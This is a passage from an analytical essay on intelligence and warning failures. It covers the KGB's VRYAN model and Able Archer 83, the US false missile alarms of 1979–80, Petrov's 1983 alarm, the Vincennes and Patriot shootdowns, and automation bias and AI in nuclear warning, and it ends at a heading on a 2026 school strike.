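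Other officials told interviewers that they had never heard of Able Archer, but this is weak evidence because Soviet officers generally knew it as part of Autumn Forge, a larger series of exercises. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then a senior member of the General Staff, did not remember the name Able Archer but remembered Autumn Forge as one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. He also said he had felt no immediate threat of war. Even the Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

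### What American intelligence said about the model

US intelligence agencies changed their assessment of the war scare, but few people learned of the change. In May and August 1984 they issued estimates, which are formal joint judgements, saying that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. By 1988 they had detailed reporting on VRYAN. In an estimate that year, they called this information "reliable" and "consistent", and said the model's results might have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. The passage was in an annex that very few officials could read. A more widely circulated estimate issued that December still repeated the old doubts.

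In discussing whom the model might have alarmed, the 1988 estimate referred to KGB headquarters, which ran it, and not to the Politburo. The board went further in one passage of its 1990 report, describing Soviet leaders as "highly dependent on a computer model." Two pages later, however, it wrote that the extent to which VRYAN was driving Politburo thinking "is not clear." It added that the model was apparently not tied to any military plans, and that there was no evidence that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on the scores. A nearby sentence mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the government has redacted the beginning, so readers cannot tell who said this or how much they knew.

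Soviet leaders could not have learned from VRYAN what NATO was doing during Able Archer, because the model compared the overall power of two countries, and a five-day staff exercise does not change a country's budget, labour force or currency reserves. Any influence would have been indirect. Over several months, a low score might have raised leaders' prior estimate of the probability of war, and they would then have found the same exercise more threatening. The board does not give the score for November 1983, so it is unclear how worrying the model's output was at the time.

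### What the East German files show

Miles argues that the KGB could not have relied on RYaN in 1983 because RYaN was still a research project. The KGB had placed it in a research institute, and until early 1985 officials usually called it a "problem" to be solved. The research included developing a computer system to analyse large amounts of intelligence about the West. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken."

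The list of indicators was also unfinished at the time of Able Archer. Jones reports, in an essay for Schaefer and colleagues, that the KGB's researchers had seven binders of possible indicators in October 1983. Miles says the final list of 292 was finished only in 1986, while Schaefer dates it to 1984 or 1985.

The Stasi doubted that the computer system would work. In August 1984 Wolf noted that, in his service's experience, Soviet plans for using computers risked never being carried out. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found references in the files to software and algorithm problems that were apparently never resolved. Miles writes that in 1986 Warsaw Pact intelligence officials still thought the technology needed significant improvement before leaders could base policy on it.

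This is strong evidence that no computer was turning RYaN's indicators into a warning in November 1983, but it doesn't show that RYaN was inactive. In his October talks with Wolf, Kryuchkov also said that some KGB officers abroad already had assignments and were reporting every two weeks. Those reports could have worried the people who read them in Moscow, even without a computer.

### Whether there were two computer systems

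Fischer found no weights or alarm threshold for RYaN's indicators in these files, which is hard to reconcile with the board's description of VRYAN as a working model that had both.

Both accounts could be right if there were two systems, one in use since 1979 that measured national power and another, still in development, that would process signs of an attack. Problems with the second system's software would then not be evidence about the first. Miles does not consider this possibility and treats VRYAN and RYaN as two names for one project. He criticises the board for calling RYaN a "major factor" in Soviet perceptions, but the passage he cites is about the computer model.

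Gordievsky's testimony gives this explanation some support. Jones quotes him describing a large computer model that gave numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors to calculate the correlation of forces. This sounds like VRYAN, but Gordievsky placed the model in the Ministry of Defence, while the board's sources placed VRYAN in the KGB. There may have been two models, or one that somebody described incorrectly.

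It is also possible that the board's sources exaggerated. They said that the KGB began running its model in 1979, the same year that, according to Jones, the KGB's research institute received orders to develop new warning methods. Someone who heard about the plans second-hand could have mistaken them for a finished machine. The Stasi's low opinion of Soviet computer projects makes this plausible. On the other hand, it would not be surprising if the Stasi had never heard of a working VRYAN, since the KGB had little reason to tell an ally about a model that contained secret figures on the Soviet economy.

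The two-systems explanation seems more likely, because it requires fewer people to have been wrong, but nobody can confirm it while the KGB's archives remain closed. The most useful documents would be the monthly reports that the KGB reportedly sent to the Politburo, especially any copies with readers' comments. RYaN's own reports from November 1983 are also missing. The monthly summaries in the East German files begin in August 1986. One calmly describes Able Archer 87 as a simulation, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and relations with the United States had improved.

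### How American analysts kept to one forecast

The board was less interested in VRYAN than in the American analysts who had dismissed the war scare. It accused them of defending a strong interpretation "by explaining away facts inconsistent with it." The analysts had no computer model, but they assumed that Soviet leaders could not seriously fear an American attack. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, told the board that he had found such a fear hard to believe because he knew the idea of an American strike was preposterous.

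By May 1984, analysts knew that the KGB had secretly ordered its officers to look for signs of an attack, which was evidence of real concern. But that month's estimate concluded that Soviet propaganda had merely "reverberated" inside the security services. Analysts also knew about the alert during Able Archer, but the estimate argued that Moscow would have alerted more than a few air units if it had expected an attack. Yet analysts had assumed that any unit they knew nothing about was not on alert, so more units may have been on alert than they realized. In August, a second estimate attributed the appearance of high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a single exercise, but the posts were still operating long after the exercise ended.

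Analysts went on defending the forecast for years. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence officer, had advised against raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert during Able Archer. As he retired in January 1989, he complained that the intelligence agencies had never dealt properly with the episode. The National Intelligence Council replied that its 1984 and 1988 estimates had reached the same broad conclusions, although it had denied in 1984 that Soviet leaders were afraid and accepted in 1988 that they were. The council also claimed that the 1984 estimates had taken account of the deaths of three Soviet leaders, but the third, Konstantin Chernenko, was still alive when those estimates came out.

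American analysts showed confirmation bias when they interpreted Soviet fear as propaganda, much as KGB officials had when they interpreted NATO's defensive procedures as possible preparations for an attack.

If Miles is right, the 1984 forecast was still correct, or close to it. The board said it was mainly criticising procedure, and a poor procedure can produce a correct answer. The board also had a preferred interpretation, since it acknowledged that some of the strange Soviet behaviour had harmless explanations but chose to treat the events as a pattern.

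### Weighing rival explanations

The board recommended that on questions vital to national survival, analysts should set out every major explanation of the evidence instead of choosing one. For the war scare it suggested three:

- Soviet leaders had not changed their thinking and were using propaganda to slow the American arms build-up.
- Factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the American threat in a power struggle, or to excuse the poor economy.
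- Soviet leaders really believed that the United States might be preparing a first strike.

Analysts would then give each explanation two weights: the probability that it was true, and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. The board wanted only rough figures, such as "two to one", and did not specify how to combine them. A simple way is to multiply them, as in this invented example:

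| Explanation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 60% | 1 | 0.60 |
| Internal politics | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Genuine fear | 15% | 20 | 3.00 |

Genuine fear is the least likely explanation in the table but has by far the largest product. A president who saw the table could still believe that the war talk was propaganda and order simple precautions, such as making exercises look less like preparations for an attack. Nothing in the 1984 estimates would have prompted him to do so. The board credits the officers in charge of Able Archer with reducing the danger by not responding to the Soviet alert, but says they acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the alert might mean.

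The board cited no trial of its method, and the method would not have corrected a bad premise on its own. An analyst who found Soviet fear preposterous could have given it a probability of 1 percent, which would have reduced its product to 0.2 and ranked it last. But the number would have been written down, so a warning officer could have challenged it. The board also endorsed an earlier panel's advice that every estimate should list future events that would change its conclusions. Listing such events in advance makes them harder to explain away when they happen.

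The method also has to include the harm of a false alarm, which the KGB's instruction "not to miss" an attack left out. An analyst in Moscow using the board's method would have had to consider the possibility of mistaking an exercise for an attack. If Soviet leaders had struck first because of that mistake, they would have started the nuclear war that RYaN was supposed to help them survive.

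## False missile alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Systems that detect missile launches by satellite and radar have produced false alarms even though, unlike RYaN, they do not depend on reports from nervous officers abroad. The best-documented American cases, in 1979 and 1980, came from the computers that handled the sensor data, while the Soviet alarm of September 1983 began with a satellite.

In the United States, satellites scanned for the heat of missile engines, and ground radars then tracked the missiles in flight. All this data went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers, to the Pentagon's command centre, and to a reserve centre in Maryland. These three posts also received data directly from the satellites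 and some of the radars, so their officers could check NORAD's analysis against some of the underlying data.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes how officers judged an alarm. The duty officers first compared their data in a missile display conference. If the threat looked possible, they called a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and set off precautions such as launching airborne command posts. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. Display conferences were routine. In 1979, officers held 1,544 of them for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack.

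### Test data taken for an attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The data came from a simulated attack that had entered the live warning system during a computer test. The operators could not immediately tell that it was false, because test scenarios have to resemble real attacks to be useful.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained what happened next in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites were working normally but had detected none of the launches on NORAD's screens, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's deputy director for operations had called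 a threat assessment conference, which concluded in less than six minutes that the threat was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's assessment took eight minutes.

The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off in response to the alarm, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. The nuclear forces stayed at their normal level of readiness. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, later complained to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the US government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable.

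Investigators never confirmed newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, wrote after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, and officials had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test facility. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives the cost as $16 million.

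### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them filler messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the machine that prepared the messages began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's display briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert, though NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned before dawn on 3 June and lasted much longer. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a second memo from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

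| Time after the first false display | Command post | Missiles displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC | 2, then quickly 200 |
| 6 minutes | SAC | 2,020 |
| 12 minutes | Pentagon | 200 |
| Shortly afterwards | Probably the Pentagon | 220, all of which had supposedly landed |

NORAD's own screens were clear, because its data reached them by a different route. It could not see what it was sending to the others. When SAC telephoned, NORAD replied that it had no sign of a launch.

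Within about two minutes of the first display, SAC's duty controller ordered its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) puts the number of bomber crews at about 100. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference and then a threat assessment conference. The second conference led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, which took off after officers had judged the warning false. It stayed in the air for several hours. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first display.

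Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Their reasons were that the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers.

The SAC controller was following standing instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack, so he did not show automation bias in any simple sense. U.S. Department of Defense officials explained that SAC took this step even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Starting engines took little effort and was easy to reverse, while bombers still on the ground when missiles arrived would be lost. After the alarms, SAC changed the rule to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

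The Pentagon escalated a warning that nobody believed, which is harder to explain. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer called the higher conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear forces analyst, finds this explanation too generous. In a 2023 reconstruction for his research project, Russian Nuclear Forces, he asks why nobody ended the alarm before even the first conference. He thinks the officers followed their checklists because no checklist allowed them to say that they distrusted the display and had no idea why it was behaving that way.

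The events of 6 June support him. NORAD had kept the faulty equipment running, hoping to reproduce the error, and had added a program to catch it, but the program failed. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, three days after an identical false alarm, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the duty officers' conference had ended.

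Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people had recognized the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. The evidence fits both views. The officers quickly worked out that the alarm was false, but they were slow to act on that judgement because their procedures were designed on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute.

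The officers were also lucky in their timing. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* points out that the Soviet Union was test-launching 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise had led to a threat assessment conference because one missile seemed to be heading for the United States. If there had been a similar launch on the night of 3 June, the sensors would have detected it, and the officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the alarm.

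After the 1979 alarm, Brown wrote that the system was fundamentally sound. The 1980 failures weakened his confidence in the computers, and he told Carter that the situation was very serious. He also worried that officers who had seen repeated false alarms would ignore a real one.

NORAD's later corrections show that the fault lay much more in the design than in the chip. It stopped testing its lines with attack messages and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Borning notes that the old messages had used none of the standard methods for detecting transmission errors.

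Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that during one of these alarms an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. It is unclear which alarm this was. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, but the Future of Life Institute places it in June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes, which fits November.

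### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

A warning system can also fail when its sensors and computers work as designed, if the designers overlooked something. On 5 October 1960, according to Borning, NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. A new radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave, so the 99.9 percent figure was meaningless.

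The Soviet alarm of 1983 had a similar cause. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system, called Oko, reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, then four more, one after another. Investigators later found that sunlight had reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle to the satellite, and that the system had classified the reflections as missile engines.

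Petrov had much less to check than the Americans did. Soviet ground radars could not see beyond the horizon, so a missile from the United States would be in the air for about 15 minutes before they could detect it. He also had little time, and later said that he and his staff spent the first 15 seconds in shock. By then, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), an alert had already gone automatically to general staff headquarters. Petrov, who could not launch anything himself, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He decided it was false.

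His main reason was that the system showed only five missiles. He expected an American first strike to be massive, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate.

He also distrusted the system, which he knew well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs. The military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

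Physics Today adds that the ground radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual. In the first few minutes this was almost no evidence against an attack, because the radars could not detect missiles still below the horizon. It became strong evidence once enough time had passed for missiles to come into view.

Petrov gave these reasons in interviews many years later, when he also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and he may have worked out some of his reasoning afterwards. The general staff had also received the alert, so other officers would have had to believe it before anyone launched a missile. Podvig, writing for Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), suspects that the usual popular account, in which Petrov alone stood between the alarm and a nuclear war, is not quite correct.

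Petrov's case shows that a prior expectation can help people catch a machine's error as well as mislead them. Petrov's expectation was more useful than the KGB's because it was specific. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so a report of five was evidence against one. KGB headquarters could interpret even NATO's defensive procedures as evidence of the attack it feared.

Petrov's rule would not have worked on every false alarm. The simulated attack of 1979 included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles and looked much as he thought a first strike should. American officers could reject it only because their satellites and radars showed no such attack.

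### What the alarm was worth as evidence

A hypothetical example shows how much Petrov's expectations could matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack beginning in any given hour is one in a million, and the warning system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once every 10,000 hours, or about every fourteen months. American experience was similar, since faults at NORAD led to two threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980.

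Over a million hours, there would be one real alarm and 100 false ones on average. The probability that a given alarm is real is therefore

1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

Now suppose that relations have become so bad that the officer on duty puts the chance of attack at one in 10,000 per hour. He would expect 100 real alarms in a million hours, along with the same 100 false ones:

100 / (100 + 100) = 50%

The machine is no more accurate than before, but the probability that its alarm is real has risen from almost zero to about one half. Borning made the same point without numbers when he warned that officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error in a time of great tension. The September 1983 alarm came at such a time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down the Korean airliner, and a low VRYAN score could have made an official think a real attack even more likely.

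The officer has not yet used what is on the screen. If only one real attack in twenty would begin with so few missiles, only 5 of the 100 attacks would look like this one. Assume that all the false alarms do:

5 / (5 + 100) ≈ 5%

So Petrov's first reason could have offset most of the effect of fear, even in an officer who thought war quite likely. This result depends on the one-in-twenty figure, which is a guess about American plans. An officer who believed that half of all attacks would open with a few missiles, perhaps to kill the Soviet leadership before the main strike, would look at the same screen and put the chance of a real attack at 33 percent.

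### Whether a better system would have been safer

Petrov's second reason was that Oko was new and unreliable, which suggests that he might have believed a better system. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that an officer in his position today might be considerably less willing to question the machine, because people increasingly rely on algorithms in daily life. People tend to make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines, which gives her argument some support.

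Better sensors produce fewer false alarms, so operators less often need to be as sceptical as Petrov was. Soviet engineers reduced the risk of another alarm like his by checking the data against a satellite in a different orbit. Keeping operators suspicious would not have been a good reason to leave the fault in place.

The invented example shows that both arguments are partly right. Suppose that engineers cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of 100, to one in a million hours. For the frightened officer looking at five missiles, the probability that the attack is real becomes

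5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%

He would be right to take this alarm more seriously, and doing so would not be automation bias. But an officer who passes on any alarm he thinks is more likely real than false would dismiss all 100 false alarms from the old system, because any alarm from that system has only a 5 percent chance of being real. With the new system, he would pass on the one false alarm that remained. The engineers would have made false alarms much rarer without making him any less likely to pass one on.

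The improved system would also lead the officer to report the five real attacks that he would have dismissed under the old one. In quiet times, when he puts the chance of attack at one in a million per hour, a warning of five missiles from the improved system would still mean only about a 5 percent chance of a real attack. The added danger arises only in crises, when a mistake would be hardest to undo.

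A government should therefore not rely on its operators' distrust as a safeguard, because they will lose that distrust as engineers make the system more reliable. A second sensor that works on a different principle does not depend on distrust. Heat from a sunlit cloud can trigger a false alarm from a satellite but will not appear on radar, so officers who fully trust both instruments can still notice that the readings conflict.

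### Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning

Podvig argues in Russian Nuclear Forces that assurances that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons leave out much of the problem, because people make these decisions using information that computers have already processed. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, gave one such assurance when he said that AI should not be in the loop or make the decisions about how and when a nuclear weapon is used. In 1980, trained officers with access to the sensor data still gave weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig asks what they would have done with a sophisticated assessment generated by AI. A call to NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

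In 1987 Borning described the military's growing interest in "data fusion", in which computers merge reports from many sources into a single picture. He warned that people would have less and less time to check the result, and that a computer would typically give no sign that it had reached the limits of its competence.

Fusion could also remove the evidence that people used to reject the earlier alarms. In June 1980 the officers noticed that the command posts had different numbers and that the sensors had detected nothing. If a program had combined all the data into one estimate and sent it to all four posts, the officers would not have seen these discrepancies. The program might have detected the contradiction and suppressed the alarm, as a well-designed one should. But its designers would have had to anticipate that kind of fault, and nobody at NORAD had anticipated that the moon could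 trigger an alarm.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise the wider debate in *Out of the Loop*. Some scholars believe AI would make nuclear crises more dangerous because events could escalate faster than people could step in. Others believe it could make them safer because more accurate and timely warning would give leaders longer to consider a response.

Missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and satellites already detect them shortly after launch, so AI cannot make detection much earlier. It could help officers resolve an ambiguous signal faster, which would have been valuable on 3 June 1980. A system that tried to warn leaders before any launch could give them days, but it would have to infer intentions from indirect signs, which RYaN did badly. Governments could also give themselves more time without AI, by no longer keeping missiles ready to launch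 within minutes. William Perry, another former US defence secretary, has called for this because of the false alarms.

Research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that some governments may want automation to make their nuclear threats more credible, a reason unrelated to accuracy. They gave British members of parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes, varying whether a human or an automated system would carry out the threat. Responses from all three groups gave some evidence, though not consistently, that the automated threat was more credible or more effective. Members of the public also thought the automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the politicians did not.

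The study concerns automated launch, and its participants reacted to an imaginary crisis, so it cannot show how AI would affect missile warning. It does identify an incentive against careful checking. A leader who wants an adversary to believe that the machine will fire has a reason to remove any officer who might decide, as Petrov did, that an alarm is false.

Kania recommends that warning systems have several separate ways to check an AI's output against what is really happening. She notes that an opponent could feed an image-recognition system data designed to fool it. An adversary who wanted to cause a false alarm would try to make it look like the attack officers expected, unlike the patterns produced by sunlight and failing chips, which experienced officers found implausible.

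## Air-defence and targeting errors: Vincennes, Patriot and Maven

The officers who judged the false missile alarms could not launch a nuclear attack themselves. Air-defence crews have as little time to decide, but they also control the weapons. In 1988 a US warship shot down an airliner even though the ship's radar data were correct. In 2003 US Army batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had misclassified. Targeting errors can also begin years before anyone fires. In 2026 missiles hit an Iranian school that US target records reportedly still listed as part of a military base.

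### What the Vincennes recorded

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that uses radar and computers to track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his report, which compares the Aegis data tapes with the crew's testimony. They differed on most of the points that had made the aircraft look like an attacking fighter:

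| | Aegis tapes | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude when the ship fired | About 12,950 feet, climbing | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, descending in several accounts |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification codes | Mode III 6760 only | Mode II 1100 and Mode III 6675 |

The codes come from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship sends a radio query and equipment on the aircraft replies automatically. Mode II is for military aircraft. Civilian aircraft reply in Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so Flight 655's correct Mode III code did not prove that it was an airliner.

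The altitude data were therefore correct and clear, but the aircraft's identity was ambiguous. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the report that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as a civilian airliner, though some later accounts say it did. Kahn and colleagues make this claim in their 2024 study, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeat it and use the shootdown as an example of harmful algorithm aversion. But the crew had no such advice to reject, and their mistake was instead to disregard correct measurements.

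### How the crew came to see a descending fighter

The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action over the Fourth of July weekend. Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a battle in April. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark. When Flight 655 took off, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

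An operator, following standing procedure, labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. He then saw a reply of Mode II 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14 on the internal radio circuit.

That reading came from a separate indicator, and Aegis never recorded a Mode II reply from the aircraft. The indicator detected replies from a chosen distance, which did not adjust as an aircraft moved. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and did not change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the indicator was still covering the area around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty's team thought a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have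 sent the reply, but could not confirm it.

The mistake thus probably began when the supervisor attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the other officers informed about aircraft, queried Flight 655 again and received only a Mode III reply. He remained convinced that it was an F-14, and another crew member labelled it as one on the large display the captain was watching.

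The crew then relied on radio warnings, which were a poor test of whether the aircraft was hostile. On the military distress frequency, they addressed an "Iranian F-14". On the civilian one they addressed an "unknown aircraft", and the investigators said such warnings did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was calling. The investigators also thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening at all. The crew nevertheless counted his silence as a sign of hostility.

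One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, some of the crew also thought the aircraft was an airliner, and the captain judged it no threat to his ship.

The last mistake came when the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator began calling out that it was descending, reportedly shouting by the end, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that listeners took it for the altitude. He might also have confused the two figures on his screen. Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what he already believes is happening.

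Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown that they were wrong. He testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large display could not show altitude. He had refused to fire at 20 miles, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He made his decision 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

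Some of the crew's memories were also unreliable. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet just before the missile hit. According to the tapes, it passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the hit, as it fell into the sea.

### What the Vincennes inquiry concluded

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. He also found that Rogers had acted prudently given what his crew told him, and he recommended no discipline. He found that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

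The two senior officers who reviewed his report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser for not checking it. Crowe thought that none of the errors was critical, and the defence secretary withdrew the censure on his advice. Crowe argued that a hostile aircraft could have used a civilian code, flown along a civilian route and still attacked from 13,000 feet.

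If Crowe was right, the premise the crew worked from mattered more than their mistakes with the data. No code, route or altitude would have cleared Flight 655. Only a radio reply or a change of course might have, and a pilot who had not heard the warnings had no reason to make either. The KGB's catalogue of war indicators had a similar fault in the way it treated exercises.

The crew's experience may also have given them a misleading base rate. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But the ships chose which aircraft to challenge, presumably because those aircraft looked suspicious. Airliners were common in the area, and ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July alone.

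The tapes were essential to the inquiry because the crew's version had already become the official one. In his first public statement, Crowe said the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's team found that all three claims were wrong. Without the tapes, the team would have had mainly the matching testimony of several witnesses.

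The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that after the inquiry, the government promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Fogarty had recommended a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft, which would have dealt directly with the false F-14 reading. He had also recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, which would at least have shown the captain the correct altitude.

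### Two friendly aircraft and the Patriot system

The Army's ground-based Patriot missile system has much in common with Aegis. It tracks aircraft and missiles and can classify them automatically by location, speed, IFF replies and electronic emissions. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

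During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Army doctrine had prepared the crews for a different kind of attack. Kahn and colleagues quote official guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice using their judgement. Patriot also had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. As a result, Kahn and colleagues write, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

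In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode rather than firing automatically, and a person approved an attack on a wrongly identified target. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system."

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", and found that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

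An invented example shows why a system designed for heavy missile attacks can be dangerous when most of the traffic is friendly. Suppose that over a whole campaign the enemy fires 10 missiles while friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights. The system recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,000 for one:

10 / (10 + 40,000 / 4,000) = 50%

Half of the tracks labelled as missiles on the screen would be friendly aircraft, even though the system would have classified 99.975 percent of friendly flights correctly. A crew trained only against simulated missile attacks would have no way of knowing this.

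Kahn and colleagues describe the Patriot crews as showing automation bias. This is plausible if the crews had evidence that the system was wrong, but the Board's criticism of the displays and software suggests that some may not have had that evidence in a usable form. Their training had also given them few reasons to doubt the system, so it is hard to say that they followed it despite having doubts.

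Kahn and colleagues use the two systems to argue that an organisation's policies can determine how people use similar technology. In their account, the Army favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy favoured human ones, and both approaches led to deaths. The comparison is based on only a few accidents, so it cannot show which policy is safer.

The Navy's preference for human decisions also allowed those decisions to rest on fixed assumptions. In 1991, three years after the loss of Flight 655, the Navy warned in a training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues that IFF equipment might be faulty. It also instructed sailors that if a contact did not give the correct reply and time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who follows that rule makes the decision personally, but the result is much the same as if the Navy had written the assumption into the software.

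### The strike on a school in Minab

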